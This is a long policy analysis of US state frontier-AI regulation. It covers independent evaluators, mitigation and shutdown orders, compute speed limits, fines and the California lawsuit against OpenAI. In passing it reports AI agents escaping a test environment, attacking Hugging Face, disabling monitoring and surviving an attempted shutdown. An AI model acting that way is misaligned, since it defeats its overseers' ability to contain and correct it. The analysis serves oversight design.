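Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced California's ASSURE Act (AB 1), and Attorney General Rob Bonta is one of its sponsors. The bill would put outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). The state would assign the evaluators, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

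Having the state assign evaluators would bring California much closer to the Gujarat system than SB 813 does. But a developer that still paid its evaluator directly could pressure it by disputing bills or delaying payment. Paying evaluators from a central fund would avoid this.

The attack on Hugging Face is a good argument for having evaluators on site. A yearly audit would probably have come too late, but a resident evaluator with access to security alerts could have asked about the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May. Without that access, even a resident evaluator might have learned nothing.

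The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. It normally moves them after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff. Fees on the industry cover most of the commission's budget. An AI laboratory would be harder to cover with one or two residents, because nobody is an expert in virology, hacking and the behavior of AI agents all together. But the residents could watch daily practice and call in specialists when they needed a test.

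A federal proposal would still have developers hire and pay their verifiers, but it would require more of the verifiers than Illinois does. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) twice a year. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the IVO would assess whether the developer's framework was adequate as well as whether the developer had complied. It would see unredacted records, and a federal center would review its findings.

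### How many evaluators there are

There is no official count of qualified evaluators, and California's registry won't open until late 2027. The outside groups that have tested leading models for catastrophic risks include METR, SecureBio, Apollo Research (which studies deception by AI models) and Irregular (which tests models' hacking abilities). There are others, but probably no more than a few dozen in the world, and most specialize in one or two risks.

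The shortage is less serious for compliance audits. Fewer than a dozen American companies probably count as large frontier developers. Accounting firms already have people who can check records and controls, though they would need to hire or borrow a few AI specialists. A state that wanted an independent safety evaluation of every major model would have much more trouble, since new models come out every few months.

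Developers and evaluators rarely publish the fees for testing. METR has said that it accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it uses free model access and computing credits from them. Irregular and Gray Swan are businesses that sell testing to AI developers and other customers. An evaluator that refuses fees still isn't fully independent, because a developer can withhold access to its next model.

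Evaluators often get only short, conditional access, as METR did in its work on Mythos 5.1 and the Hugging Face attack. Developers may also control what evaluators publish. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text first.

Anthropic proposed better terms in a June 2026 policy framework, which the Assembly committee quotes. Evaluators would see the unredacted risk report and the developer's most capable models. They could publish almost anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how the developer had treated them. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators wouldn't depend on any single developer.

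Government laboratories don't need fees from developers, but they are expensive. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. AISI also relies on developers' cooperation to test models before release, so public funding doesn't guarantee access.

### Whether private verifiers will be captured

A checker is "captured" when it comes to serve the company it is supposed to check. Credit rating agencies are the usual warning, because the banks that created mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis also paid the agencies that rated them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, found that Moody's downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

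IVOs could face similar pressure. They would have few possible customers, so losing one could cost an IVO much of its income. SB 813 also requires the working groups that advise on the criteria for IVOs to include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the technology well, but their employers would benefit from criteria that admitted lenient verifiers.

Defenders of private verification reply that governments can't hire enough experts and that detailed rules go out of date too quickly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, one of the experts California consulted this year, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). In their plan, the government sets the outcomes it wants, private regulators compete to find the best ways to achieve them, and the government revokes the license of any that fail. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic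 group, made a similar case for SB 813 in July, when the bill still included the commission that would have set standards.

Without that commission, the defense is weaker. If the state hasn't specified the outcome it wants, it can't easily tell whether an IVO has failed to deliver it, and competition may favor whichever IVO is easiest to please. SB 813 sensibly bans payments that depend on the result, but a developer can still hire a different IVO the next year, which is the pressure Gujarat's auditors faced under the old system.

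The Government Operations Agency can still reduce the risk when it writes the IVO criteria, because SB 813 lists only the minimum the agency must consider. It could limit how much of an IVO's income comes from one developer, require IVOs to disclose their fees, and test applicants on models with planted faults. Assigning IVOs to developers at random would need a new law.

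## Required mitigations and shutdown orders

A mitigation order legally requires a developer to change its safeguards, its model or how it uses the model. It differs from a test order, which only produces evidence, and from a fine, which punishes something the company has already done. Developers often take the same measures voluntarily. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment, but the company could restart it whenever it liked. Under an order, it would have needed permission from an official or a court.

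### Six kinds of order

The table starts with the mildest order and ends with the most severe.

| Order | Finding that would justify it | Who in a state could impose it today | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective plan: the developer writes and follows a plan to fix a weakness | The developer skipped a step that its framework promised | The Attorney General could negotiate one in a settlement | Amend or cancel the plan; the main loss is staff time |
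| Stronger safeguards, such as stricter filters on biology requests | Attackers repeatedly get past the safeguards of a model with a dangerous ability | Perhaps a court, if the framework promised those safeguards | Loosen the filters |
| Restricted access: only approved customers may use the model | The ability is dangerous in strangers' hands, and better filters aren't ready | Nobody, except perhaps the governor in a declared emergency | Reopen access, though some customers may have left |
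| Delayed release | An important test is missing or its result is near a threshold, and a release would be hard to reverse | Perhaps a court, if the framework requires that test before release | Release the model; the company can't recover the lost time |
| Pause in internal use | The model has escaped its controls or deceived its overseers | Nobody, except perhaps the governor in a declared emergency | Restart from a saved copy |
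| Shutdown | Serious harm is happening or imminent, and milder orders would fail or take too long | Nobody, except perhaps the governor in a declared emergency | Restart from a saved copy; harm to users during the outage may be permanent |

None of the three state laws lets an official issue any of these orders. Under older laws, a judge could grant an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, covers unlawful business practices, and breaking a framework is arguably one. But the judge would need a violation to act on, and a developer can release a dangerous model without committing one.

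California's Emergency Services Act lets the governor declare a state of emergency when people or property face "extreme peril", and it lists cyberterrorism among the possible causes. The governor can then use all the state's police power in the affected area. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, urged Governor Newsom in November to call a special session or use existing authorities to act on his advisers' recommendations, according to Newsroom America. But legislators wrote the act mainly for disasters such as fires and floods, so a developer would probably dispute whether an alarming test result counts as extreme peril.

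Officials in New York and Illinois can't use the registration requirement to stop a dangerous model whose developer has filed the form, even though registration resembles a license.

### Why the enacted laws set no safety level

The three laws mostly hold a developer to its own framework because legislators didn't think they knew enough to write a better standard. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* calls this problem an "evidence dilemma": acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 was a compromise that requires disclosure now so that the state can use what it learns to write better rules later.

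Holding each company to its own promises was reasonable in 2025, when nobody could say what score on which test made a model too dangerous to release. But it makes the law's strength depend on what each company promises, and a company can weaken a promise by publishing the change with a justification. An Attorney General might win a case over a broken promise that the company no longer has to keep.

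### The stronger powers that legislators dropped

California came close to setting an outside standard. The Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing such a model, or using it for most purposes, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

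The bill set no numerical threshold for unreasonable risk. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how rigorously it investigated the risks, whether it followed its safety protocol, and how that protocol compared with those of similar companies. So a developer that followed a weak protocol could still have lost in court, which is the main difference from SB 53.

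SB 1047 also contained the original "kill switch". The bill required a developer, before training began, to be able to promptly stop the training and shut down every copy of the model it controlled. The developer's protocol had to describe in detail when it would do so. Companies that rented out large computing clusters also had to be able to cut off customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. But the bill gave no official the power to order a shutdown directly. The Attorney General would have had to sue for an injunction.

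The ban on unreasonable risk covered a developer's internal use of a model, with an exception for training and "reasonable evaluation". This exception would have mattered in July 2026, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI could have argued that the ban didn't apply, and the state could have answered that the evaluation was no longer reasonable once agents had repeatedly broken out of it. The bill also imposed a general duty of reasonable care, without this exception.

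Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he called for regulation based on "empirical evidence and science" and objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions", as quoted in *California's AI contradiction* by the R Street Institute, a free-market research group. He also argued that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. That is a good reason to widen a law, but not a strong reason to leave the largest models without a standard. His objection about basic functions is fairer, since the bill's paperwork applied to a model even if customers used it only to write emails. But the same model can also help with a cyberattack, so one customer's harmless use is little evidence of what it could do for another.

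New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the original RAISE bill. Under that bill, a large developer could not release a frontier model whose release posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended law dropped both the ban and a yearly independent audit. New York's Attorney General can therefore punish a company under the act for breaking its framework, but not for having a framework that allows too much risk.

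### California's November 2026 recommendations

*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Newsom, facing alarm over AI models that had escaped their developers' control, ordered state agencies on September 18 to draft new safety plans that revived parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier. The recommendations that followed on November 18 would go further than the bill in several ways.

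The Governor of California's summary proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, which would create a minimum level of safety that developers don't choose for themselves. Companies would also need verified protocols for containing and shutting down a dangerous model, so someone would have to check them before an emergency. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. It could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

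The shutdown power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). If a law kept this condition, officials would have to contact the developer first. That could delay them by a few hours, but it would give the company a chance to correct a mistake or offer a less disruptive fix.

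The advisers also recommended several measures that would help officials find out when they needed to issue an order:

- Developers would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.
- Whistleblower protections would cover contractors and former employees.
- Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.
- The state would license auditors, could revoke their licenses, and would consider assigning their work itself.

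They also proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for risk managers, argues that a law can authorize a shutdown "in a sentence" without settling what evidence triggers it, who decides, or whether anyone has tested the procedure. This criticism may apply less to the recommendations than to the headlines about them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said the report contained detailed guidance on emergency shutdowns. He also said it included a ban on recursive self-improvement, while the governor's summary describes a power to cap it. A cap could allow a little of it or none, so much will depend on the wording of any eventual bill.

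### The December bills

On December 7, California lawmakers introduced two bills that would turn much of this into law. The ASSURE Act (AB 1), which would also place evaluators inside AI companies, would let California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek. OES could use its emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to force a company to disclose information about one, according to a summary by the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author. Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. The strongest duties would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, including those with few customers, which the current revenue test can miss.

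Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27) deals with the speed of development. The bill would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among research, customers and risk mitigation, and outsiders would verify the figures. OES could limit the computing power a company uses for frontier research, require it to devote a minimum share to mitigation, and delay or restrict its internal use of models that automate AI research.

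AB 1's emergency orders respond to a particular danger, while SB 27's limits could apply to a company whose models had never caused trouble, so the case for those limits depends much more on forecasts. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsors both bills, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, though he acknowledges great uncertainty.

### Speed limits and Amodei's plan

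Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed federal legislation on many of the same subjects. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

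His plan would let the government block the release of a model, or its training and use inside a company, if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. A "well-defined administrative process" would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. The plan is broader than Anthropic's June proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which would have let the government "block or deter the deployment" of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm and warned against heavy-handed regulation.

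Amodei points out that self-improvement is a matter of degree. Companies have used AI for years to write code that filters training data, and few people would want to ban that. At the other extreme, a model might design its successor, which designs the next one, without any human understanding the process. He proposes separating the two with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

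Suppose a company finishes a much stronger model every 120 days and has to wait 75 days before using it for research. Its researchers would work with the previous model about 63% of the time. The wait would slow research without stopping it, and would give staff and outside evaluators time to study the new model before researchers used it to build another.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates how much time such rules would gain.

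| Measure | Estimated delay until AI fully automates AI research | Estimated delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are median estimates from a model with very wide uncertainty. The figures for the longer wait assume it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might be able to avoid the wait by making many small upgrades instead of a few large ones.

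Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait voluntarily and may lengthen it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company is also postponing a large training run by six weeks. In Lifland's model, the benefit of that postponement is only two or three days because the company's other research continues.

Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power a company spends on AI research, which is one of the powers in SB 27. A cap avoids the need to decide whether a model is "significantly" better, but somebody still has to decide what counts as AI research, and a company could label an experiment as customer service. SB 27's independent checks on the monthly figures would therefore be essential. Lifland also thinks even 90 days is far too short, and would rather pause AI research while the United States seeks an agreement with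 China. If he is right about how long the safety research will take, no state could secure enough time for it by itself.

### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission already has many of the powers that California is considering. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it may require the provider of a general-purpose model to:

- take appropriate measures to comply with the act's basic duties, such as those on documentation;
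- put mitigations in place, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The act calls these demands requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine.

If the company offers changes during a structured dialogue with the AI Office, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. A US state could easily copy this procedure. The company knows which fix will do the least damage to its product, and the regulator gets a commitment it can enforce.

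Article 93 would be less useful in an emergency. The Commission has to evaluate a model before it can require mitigations for a systemic risk, and the article has no separate fast procedure for a model that is already causing harm. California's proposals include a quick order for emergencies but, so far, less detail on ordinary cases.

### A model used only inside the company

An order to stop using an internal model would affect no customers, so issuing one by mistake would usually do less harm than mistakenly ordering a developer to withdraw a product. But officials would have trouble knowing when to issue one, because they may have only a quarterly summary and whatever incident reports the developer files. The EU AI Act is not much help, since it mainly covers models on the EU market and largely leaves out purely internal ones.

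Officials would also have trouble confirming that the company had obeyed. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported that it had shut down every version of its research model, but later found another one. A good order would therefore require the company to list every copy, including versions trained further for a special purpose. It would also require the company to cancel the passwords and access keys that the agents had collected, so that another model couldn't reuse them, as one did at OpenAI.

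A full pause may be unnecessary. If a model misuses its internet access, the developer could take the model offline and let researchers keep studying it. This would preserve some of the safety research that a pause would interrupt, and an evaluator inside the company could check that the model stays offline.

### A model whose weights are already public

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run a copy. SB 1047 therefore defined a full shutdown to cover only copies that the developer controlled. An order to Z.ai, for instance, could close the company's service for GLM-5.2 but would not affect a copy on a computer in Fresno. A recall under Article 93 would have the same limit.

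After a model's weights are published, states could try to regulate the businesses that distribute or run it. A law might require websites to stop distributing the weights, or cloud companies to cut off customers who use the model for attacks. SB 1047's duty on cloud companies would have been little use here, because it covered only customers with enough computing power to train a huge model, and running a finished model takes far less. It may be better to protect the likely targets. If the model can exploit a particular software flaw, officials can warn the people who use that software and help them fix it.

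The only order likely to work is therefore a delay before publication. Unlike publication, a delay can be reversed if it proves mistaken. This justifies requiring more tests before a company publishes weights than before it opens an ordinary online service, including a test of what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards through further training. However, the developer could argue that publishing weights is speech. American courts rarely let officials block speech in advance, and they haven't settled whether model weights count as speech.

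### A model that hospitals or utilities depend on

A sudden shutdown could injure people if a hospital used the model to monitor patients for dangerous changes. SB 1047 required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, but left them to decide what to do about that risk.

Before an emergency, an official would need to know who depends on a model. A developer could keep a list of customers in health care, energy and water, and test whether they can switch to an older model. A shutdown order could then end public access immediately but let hospitals keep a version without internet access for another 72 hours. The exception should depend on how a hospital uses the model, because one that uses it only to write letters can manage without it for a few days.

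The exception would be harder to defend if the hospital's own copy were the danger, for example because an agent had begun changing records. A manual procedure might then be safer than the model, even if slower. Hospitals already prepare for computer failures and could practice for this one the same way.

### Whether to act before anyone proves harm

Regulators risk acting too late if they wait for proof and stopping a harmless model if they don't. How sure they must be before acting depends partly on the cost of each mistake. Suppose officials suspect that a model is helping attackers. If they are right, it causes $1 billion in damage a day. Limiting it to approved customers would cost $5 million a day and prevent 80% of the damage, while shutting it down would cost $30 million and prevent all of it.

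Restricting access is worthwhile if the probability that the officials are right is above

5 / 800 ≈ 0.6%.

Compared with doing nothing, a shutdown is worthwhile above 30 / 1,000, or 3%. But officials should compare it with the restriction, which they could impose instead. The shutdown costs another $25 million a day and prevents another $200 million in damage, so it is worthwhile only above

25 / 200 = 12.5%.

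If hospitals depended on the model and a shutdown cost $100 million a day, the figure would rise to 95 / 200, or 47.5%. These numbers are invented, and in practice officials would have to guess most of them. Still, they suggest that a law should let officials impose mild orders on fairly weak evidence but require them, before shutting a model down, to explain why a milder order wouldn't be enough.

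Opponents of early action also doubt that a state office can make these judgments well, since the developer knows its model better than anyone else and OES mostly deals with natural disasters. Lifland accepts that disputes over whether to block a model are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is immature. He still supports the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Officials would need less technical expertise if they specified a result and let the developer choose the method. An order might require a company to stop a particular kind of attack within five days without telling its engineers how to build the filter.

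More seriously, shutdown powers could make reports less candid. Developers already have reasons to test too little, and the threat of losing a product launch would give them another. This is a good reason to combine mitigation powers with independent testing, and to treat a company more leniently if it reports a problem early and fixes it.

The constitutional right to due process normally requires the government to give notice and a hearing before it takes away someone's liberty or property. The US Supreme Court allows exceptions when officials have to act quickly. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let federal inspectors immediately stop mining that put the public in imminent danger. The law gave inspectors specific standards to apply, and a mining company could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

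An AI law could similarly let OES issue a shutdown order that expires after seven days unless a judge extends it. OES would have to explain the order in writing, and the company could challenge it immediately. The order would require the developer to keep the weights and logs, so that it could restart the model and both sides would have evidence for the hearing. A judge could review confidential details in private, but a public notice that the order exists would make it harder for officials to use the power for political reasons.

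The speed of a response also depends on how soon officials learn of the problem. OpenAI took a week to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. Until then, an official with the power to shut down any model in a minute would not have known which one to stop. AB 1's 24-hour reporting deadline would help only after the developer had discovered the problem, so an emergency power would also need better monitoring inside the companies.

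## Penalties and court action

An official who finds a violation today can't order the developer to fix its model, but the state's Attorney General can sue. The three AI laws allow fairly small fines for a short list of violations. Older consumer protection and public nuisance laws allow larger penalties and let courts order a developer to change its conduct. California relied on these older laws when it sued OpenAI in November 2026.

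### What the state has to prove

The fines apply only to large frontier developers, so the state must first show that the company exceeds the computing and revenue thresholds. The laws don't mention a standard of proof, so the state presumably has to meet the ordinary civil standard by showing that its claims are more likely than not to be true.

If a report is missing, the state has to prove that the developer had a duty to make one. This is easy for a transparency report, because a model's release is public, but harder for an internal-use summary, because the developer only has to summarize assessments it made. The developer's best defense will usually be that it had no duty to report, for example because an upgraded model wasn't "substantially modified". The statutes don't require intent, so an honest oversight is still a violation, but it should lead to a smaller fine because all three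 laws tie the amount to severity.

A late incident report is also a violation, because the penalty sections cover a failure to report "as required". Disputes will probably be about when the deadline started. In California it starts when the developer discovers the incident, but in New York and Illinois a reasonable belief that one has occurred is enough. An engineer's worried message about a security alert might therefore prove that a report was late in those two states but not in California.

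To penalize a false or misleading statement, the state must show that the error was material and concerned catastrophic risk, the company's management of it, or its compliance with its framework. California makes an exception for statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith, and New York and Illinois copied it. Suppose a developer reports that its model can't carry out cyberattacks, but its staff forgot to turn on the model's tools during the test. The developer acted in good faith, but a court might find it unreasonable to publish the result without checking the set-up. If an executive cites a careful outside evaluation and hides a more alarming internal one, the statement may look reasonable but isn't in good faith. Courts usually require the party relying on an exception to prove that it qualifies, but no court is known to have applied that rule to this exception.

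Davis Polk, a law firm, writes that New York's act doesn't provide for enforcement against frontier developers that make false statements about catastrophic risk. This gap seems to affect only smaller developers, because the New York State Senate's text of the act penalizes large frontier developers for any statement that violates its ban on false statements.

The good-faith exception doesn't cover a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The state has to prove that the framework contained a promise, that the promise applied, and that the developer didn't keep it. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading of its framework would therefore not be a complete defense if a court preferred the Midas Project's, though it could reduce the fine.

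A developer might also claim that it changed its framework before the alleged violation. The laws allow 30 days to publish a material change, so a company accused of a June 1 violation could publish a new version on June 25 and argue that the change took effect in late May. An investigator would need the company's internal records to establish when it approved the change.

### The maximum fines

Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) reproduces California's penalty section, and Latham & Watkins compare the amounts in the three states.

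| Violation | California | New York (from January 2027) | Illinois (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or late report | $1 million | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| False or misleading statement | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Same as New York |
| Broken framework | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Same as New York, but only from 2028 |
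| No yearly audit | No such duty | No such duty | $1 million, then $3 million, from 2028 |
| No registration | No such duty | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid fees | Same as New York |

Earlier versions of both laws set higher fines. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. New York's amendments cut the state's fines from $10 million and $30 million to the current $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster.

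None of the laws defines a single violation. Suppose a developer makes the same four false claims in its reports on three models. A court could count one misleading campaign, three reports or 12 statements, so the maximum in California could be $1 million, $3 million or $12 million. In New York the 12 statements could cost

$1 million + 11 × $3 million = $34 million.

But if a "subsequent" violation means one committed after a court has penalized the company, the New York maximum would also be $12 million. It is also unclear whether a report that is 30 days late counts as 30 violations. It probably doesn't, because New York and Illinois set a daily penalty for failing to register but not for late reports.

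### Who can act, and what a court can order

In all three states, only the Attorney General can sue for the larger fines. New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) can itself impose the $1,000 daily penalty, after notice and a hearing, on a company that fails to register, correct false information in its registration, or pay its share of the office's costs. A company that ignored one of these duties for a year would owe $365,000. DFS can't fine a company for a misleading risk report, so it would have to send the case to the Attorney General. The Illinois General Assembly gave the state's emergency-management agency the same limited power.

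New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits under their acts. California's SB 53 lets employees who work on critical safety risks sue over retaliation and ask a judge for an injunction, but it doesn't mention injunctions anywhere else. For other violations, all three laws provide only for monetary penalties.

However, each law preserves remedies under existing law. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the clause covers "any rights or remedies under existing law". An Attorney General can therefore use other statutes to seek a court order requiring a developer to act.

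### California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A practice is "unlawful" if it breaks almost any other law, so a violation of SB 53 should qualify. A judge could then order a developer to carry out the safety test that its framework promised. No court is known to have issued such an order over an SB 53 violation.

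The word "fraudulent" may be even more useful to the state. It covers practices likely to deceive the public, even if nobody intended to. A developer could reply that this reading would make SB 53's good-faith exception pointless. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that nobody can use the Unfair Competition Law to attack conduct that another statute clearly permits. But the state probably has the better argument, because SB 53's exception only makes one particular ban inapplicable and doesn't permit misleading statements.

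A deception claim works better for system cards and safety promises on a website than for internal-use summaries, because the public doesn't see those confidential filings.

The fine of up to $2,500 applies to each violation, so the total can be very large. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted individual misleading communications and charged $1,250 for each, so the total represents roughly 242,000 violations. If a million Californians read a false claim about a model's safety and a court counted each reader as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. A judge would almost certainly impose much less, partly because the constitution prohibits excessive fines. Still, a rich company could owe far more under the general law than under the AI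 law.

### New York, Illinois and investors

Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the Attorney General investigate repeated or persistent fraud or illegality and sue over it. A court can order the company to stop and to repay its victims. The state doesn't have to prove an intent to deceive, and "repeated" can include a single act that affects more than one person. One false transparency report that misled many customers might therefore be enough. Breaking the RAISE Act several times could count as persistent illegality.

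New York also has a general consumer protection law, which the FAIR Business Practices Act recently extended from deceptive practices to unfair and abusive ones. Abuse can include taking advantage of a person's reasonable reliance on a company to act in their interests, according to the National Law Review. But legislators later removed a passage stating that the Attorney General's power isn't limited to "consumer-oriented" acts, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices*. A developer could now argue more easily that the law doesn't cover a report meant for officials. Illinois's consumer fraud law allows injunctions and penalties of up to $50,000.

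A safety claim can also mislead investors. New York's Martin Act lets the Attorney General bring a civil case for securities fraud without proving intent, and it can apply to private companies that sell shares. The state would still have to show that the claim mattered to a reasonable investor. It failed to show this in *People v. Exxon Mobil* (2019), where it accused Exxon of misleading investors about how the company estimated the future cost of climate rules. An AI developer would probably argue, as Exxon did, that investors weren't relying on that kind of internal risk estimate.

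These laws share SB 53's main gap, since they don't reach a company that honestly describes a weak framework and follows it.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Public nuisance law may fill some of that gap, because it concerns danger to the public and doesn't require a false statement. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, relied partly on it in the case he filed in San Francisco on November 16 over the attack on Hugging Face. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisances, but not SB 53. As of early December, nobody had publicly reported a penalty under SB 53.

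Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment while assuring the public that it kept strict control. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the company's technical reports and stronger safeguards.

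The lawsuit followed a formal investigation announced in August and a subpoena, described in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The lawsuit came 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, which is quick for a complicated case but far too slow to contain a model that is still causing harm.

The nuisance claim is risky. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld the finding that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. They settled for $305 million in 2019, 19 years after the lawsuit began. Oklahoma's highest court took a much narrower view of public nuisance in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioids. OpenAI could also argue that the attack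 is over and there is nothing left to stop. Bonta could respond by pointing to the company's disclosure in October, reported by Boone, that AI agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring.

Other states may follow. In August, a coalition of attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have violated consumer protection and data-privacy laws, according to City & State PA (2026). KQED notes that OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure was tied to an agreement with Bonta. That agreement could give him more influence over OpenAI, but not over its competitors.

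### Whether the fines are large enough to deter

If a company has a 10% chance of getting caught, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000. Even the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, with revenue of just over $500 million a year, takes in that much in less than two hours.

Suppose a developer skips a promised test and releases its model two weeks early. The model brings in $5 million a day, or $70 million in total. Much of that isn't extra profit, because running the model costs money and some customers would have waited. If a fifth of it is real gain, the company is $14 million better off. A fine deters a company that cares only about profit if

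chance of getting caught × fine > gain,

so at 10% the fine would have to exceed $140 million. Restoring the $10 million maximum from earlier versions of SB 53 would raise the expected cost to only $1 million. Better detection wouldn't be enough by itself either, because a company certain to pay $1 million would still come out $13 million ahead.

A fine based on revenue, like the EU AI Act's maximum of 3%, would work better. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, so a 10% chance of paying it would have an expected cost of $30 million.

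Defenders of the small fines can reply that companies fear other consequences more, though in this example those consequences would have to cost more than $139 million to make up the difference. A lawsuit lets the state obtain a company's emails and question executives under oath, and the evidence can help customers and shareholders bring their own cases. Business customers can often cancel their contracts if a supplier breaks the law. Bad publicity can also make it harder to recruit staff or raise money.

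SB 53's fines fall on the company, but other laws can reach individual executives, who may worry most about their own liability. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (SiliconANGLE, *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In 2022, a federal jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing the Federal Trade Commission by hiding a data breach. He received three years' probation. New York also makes it a crime to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains false information. That law could apply to an internal-use summary.

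This reply is convincing about outright lies, since few executives would risk prosecution to release a model two weeks early. It is much less convincing about thin reports, vague promises and skipped tests, which rarely cause a scandal and would be hard to prosecute as crimes. Publicity also does little about violations that outsiders never learn of.

### The Cruise robotaxi case

The best American precedent for punishing a misleading safety report is the case of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission.

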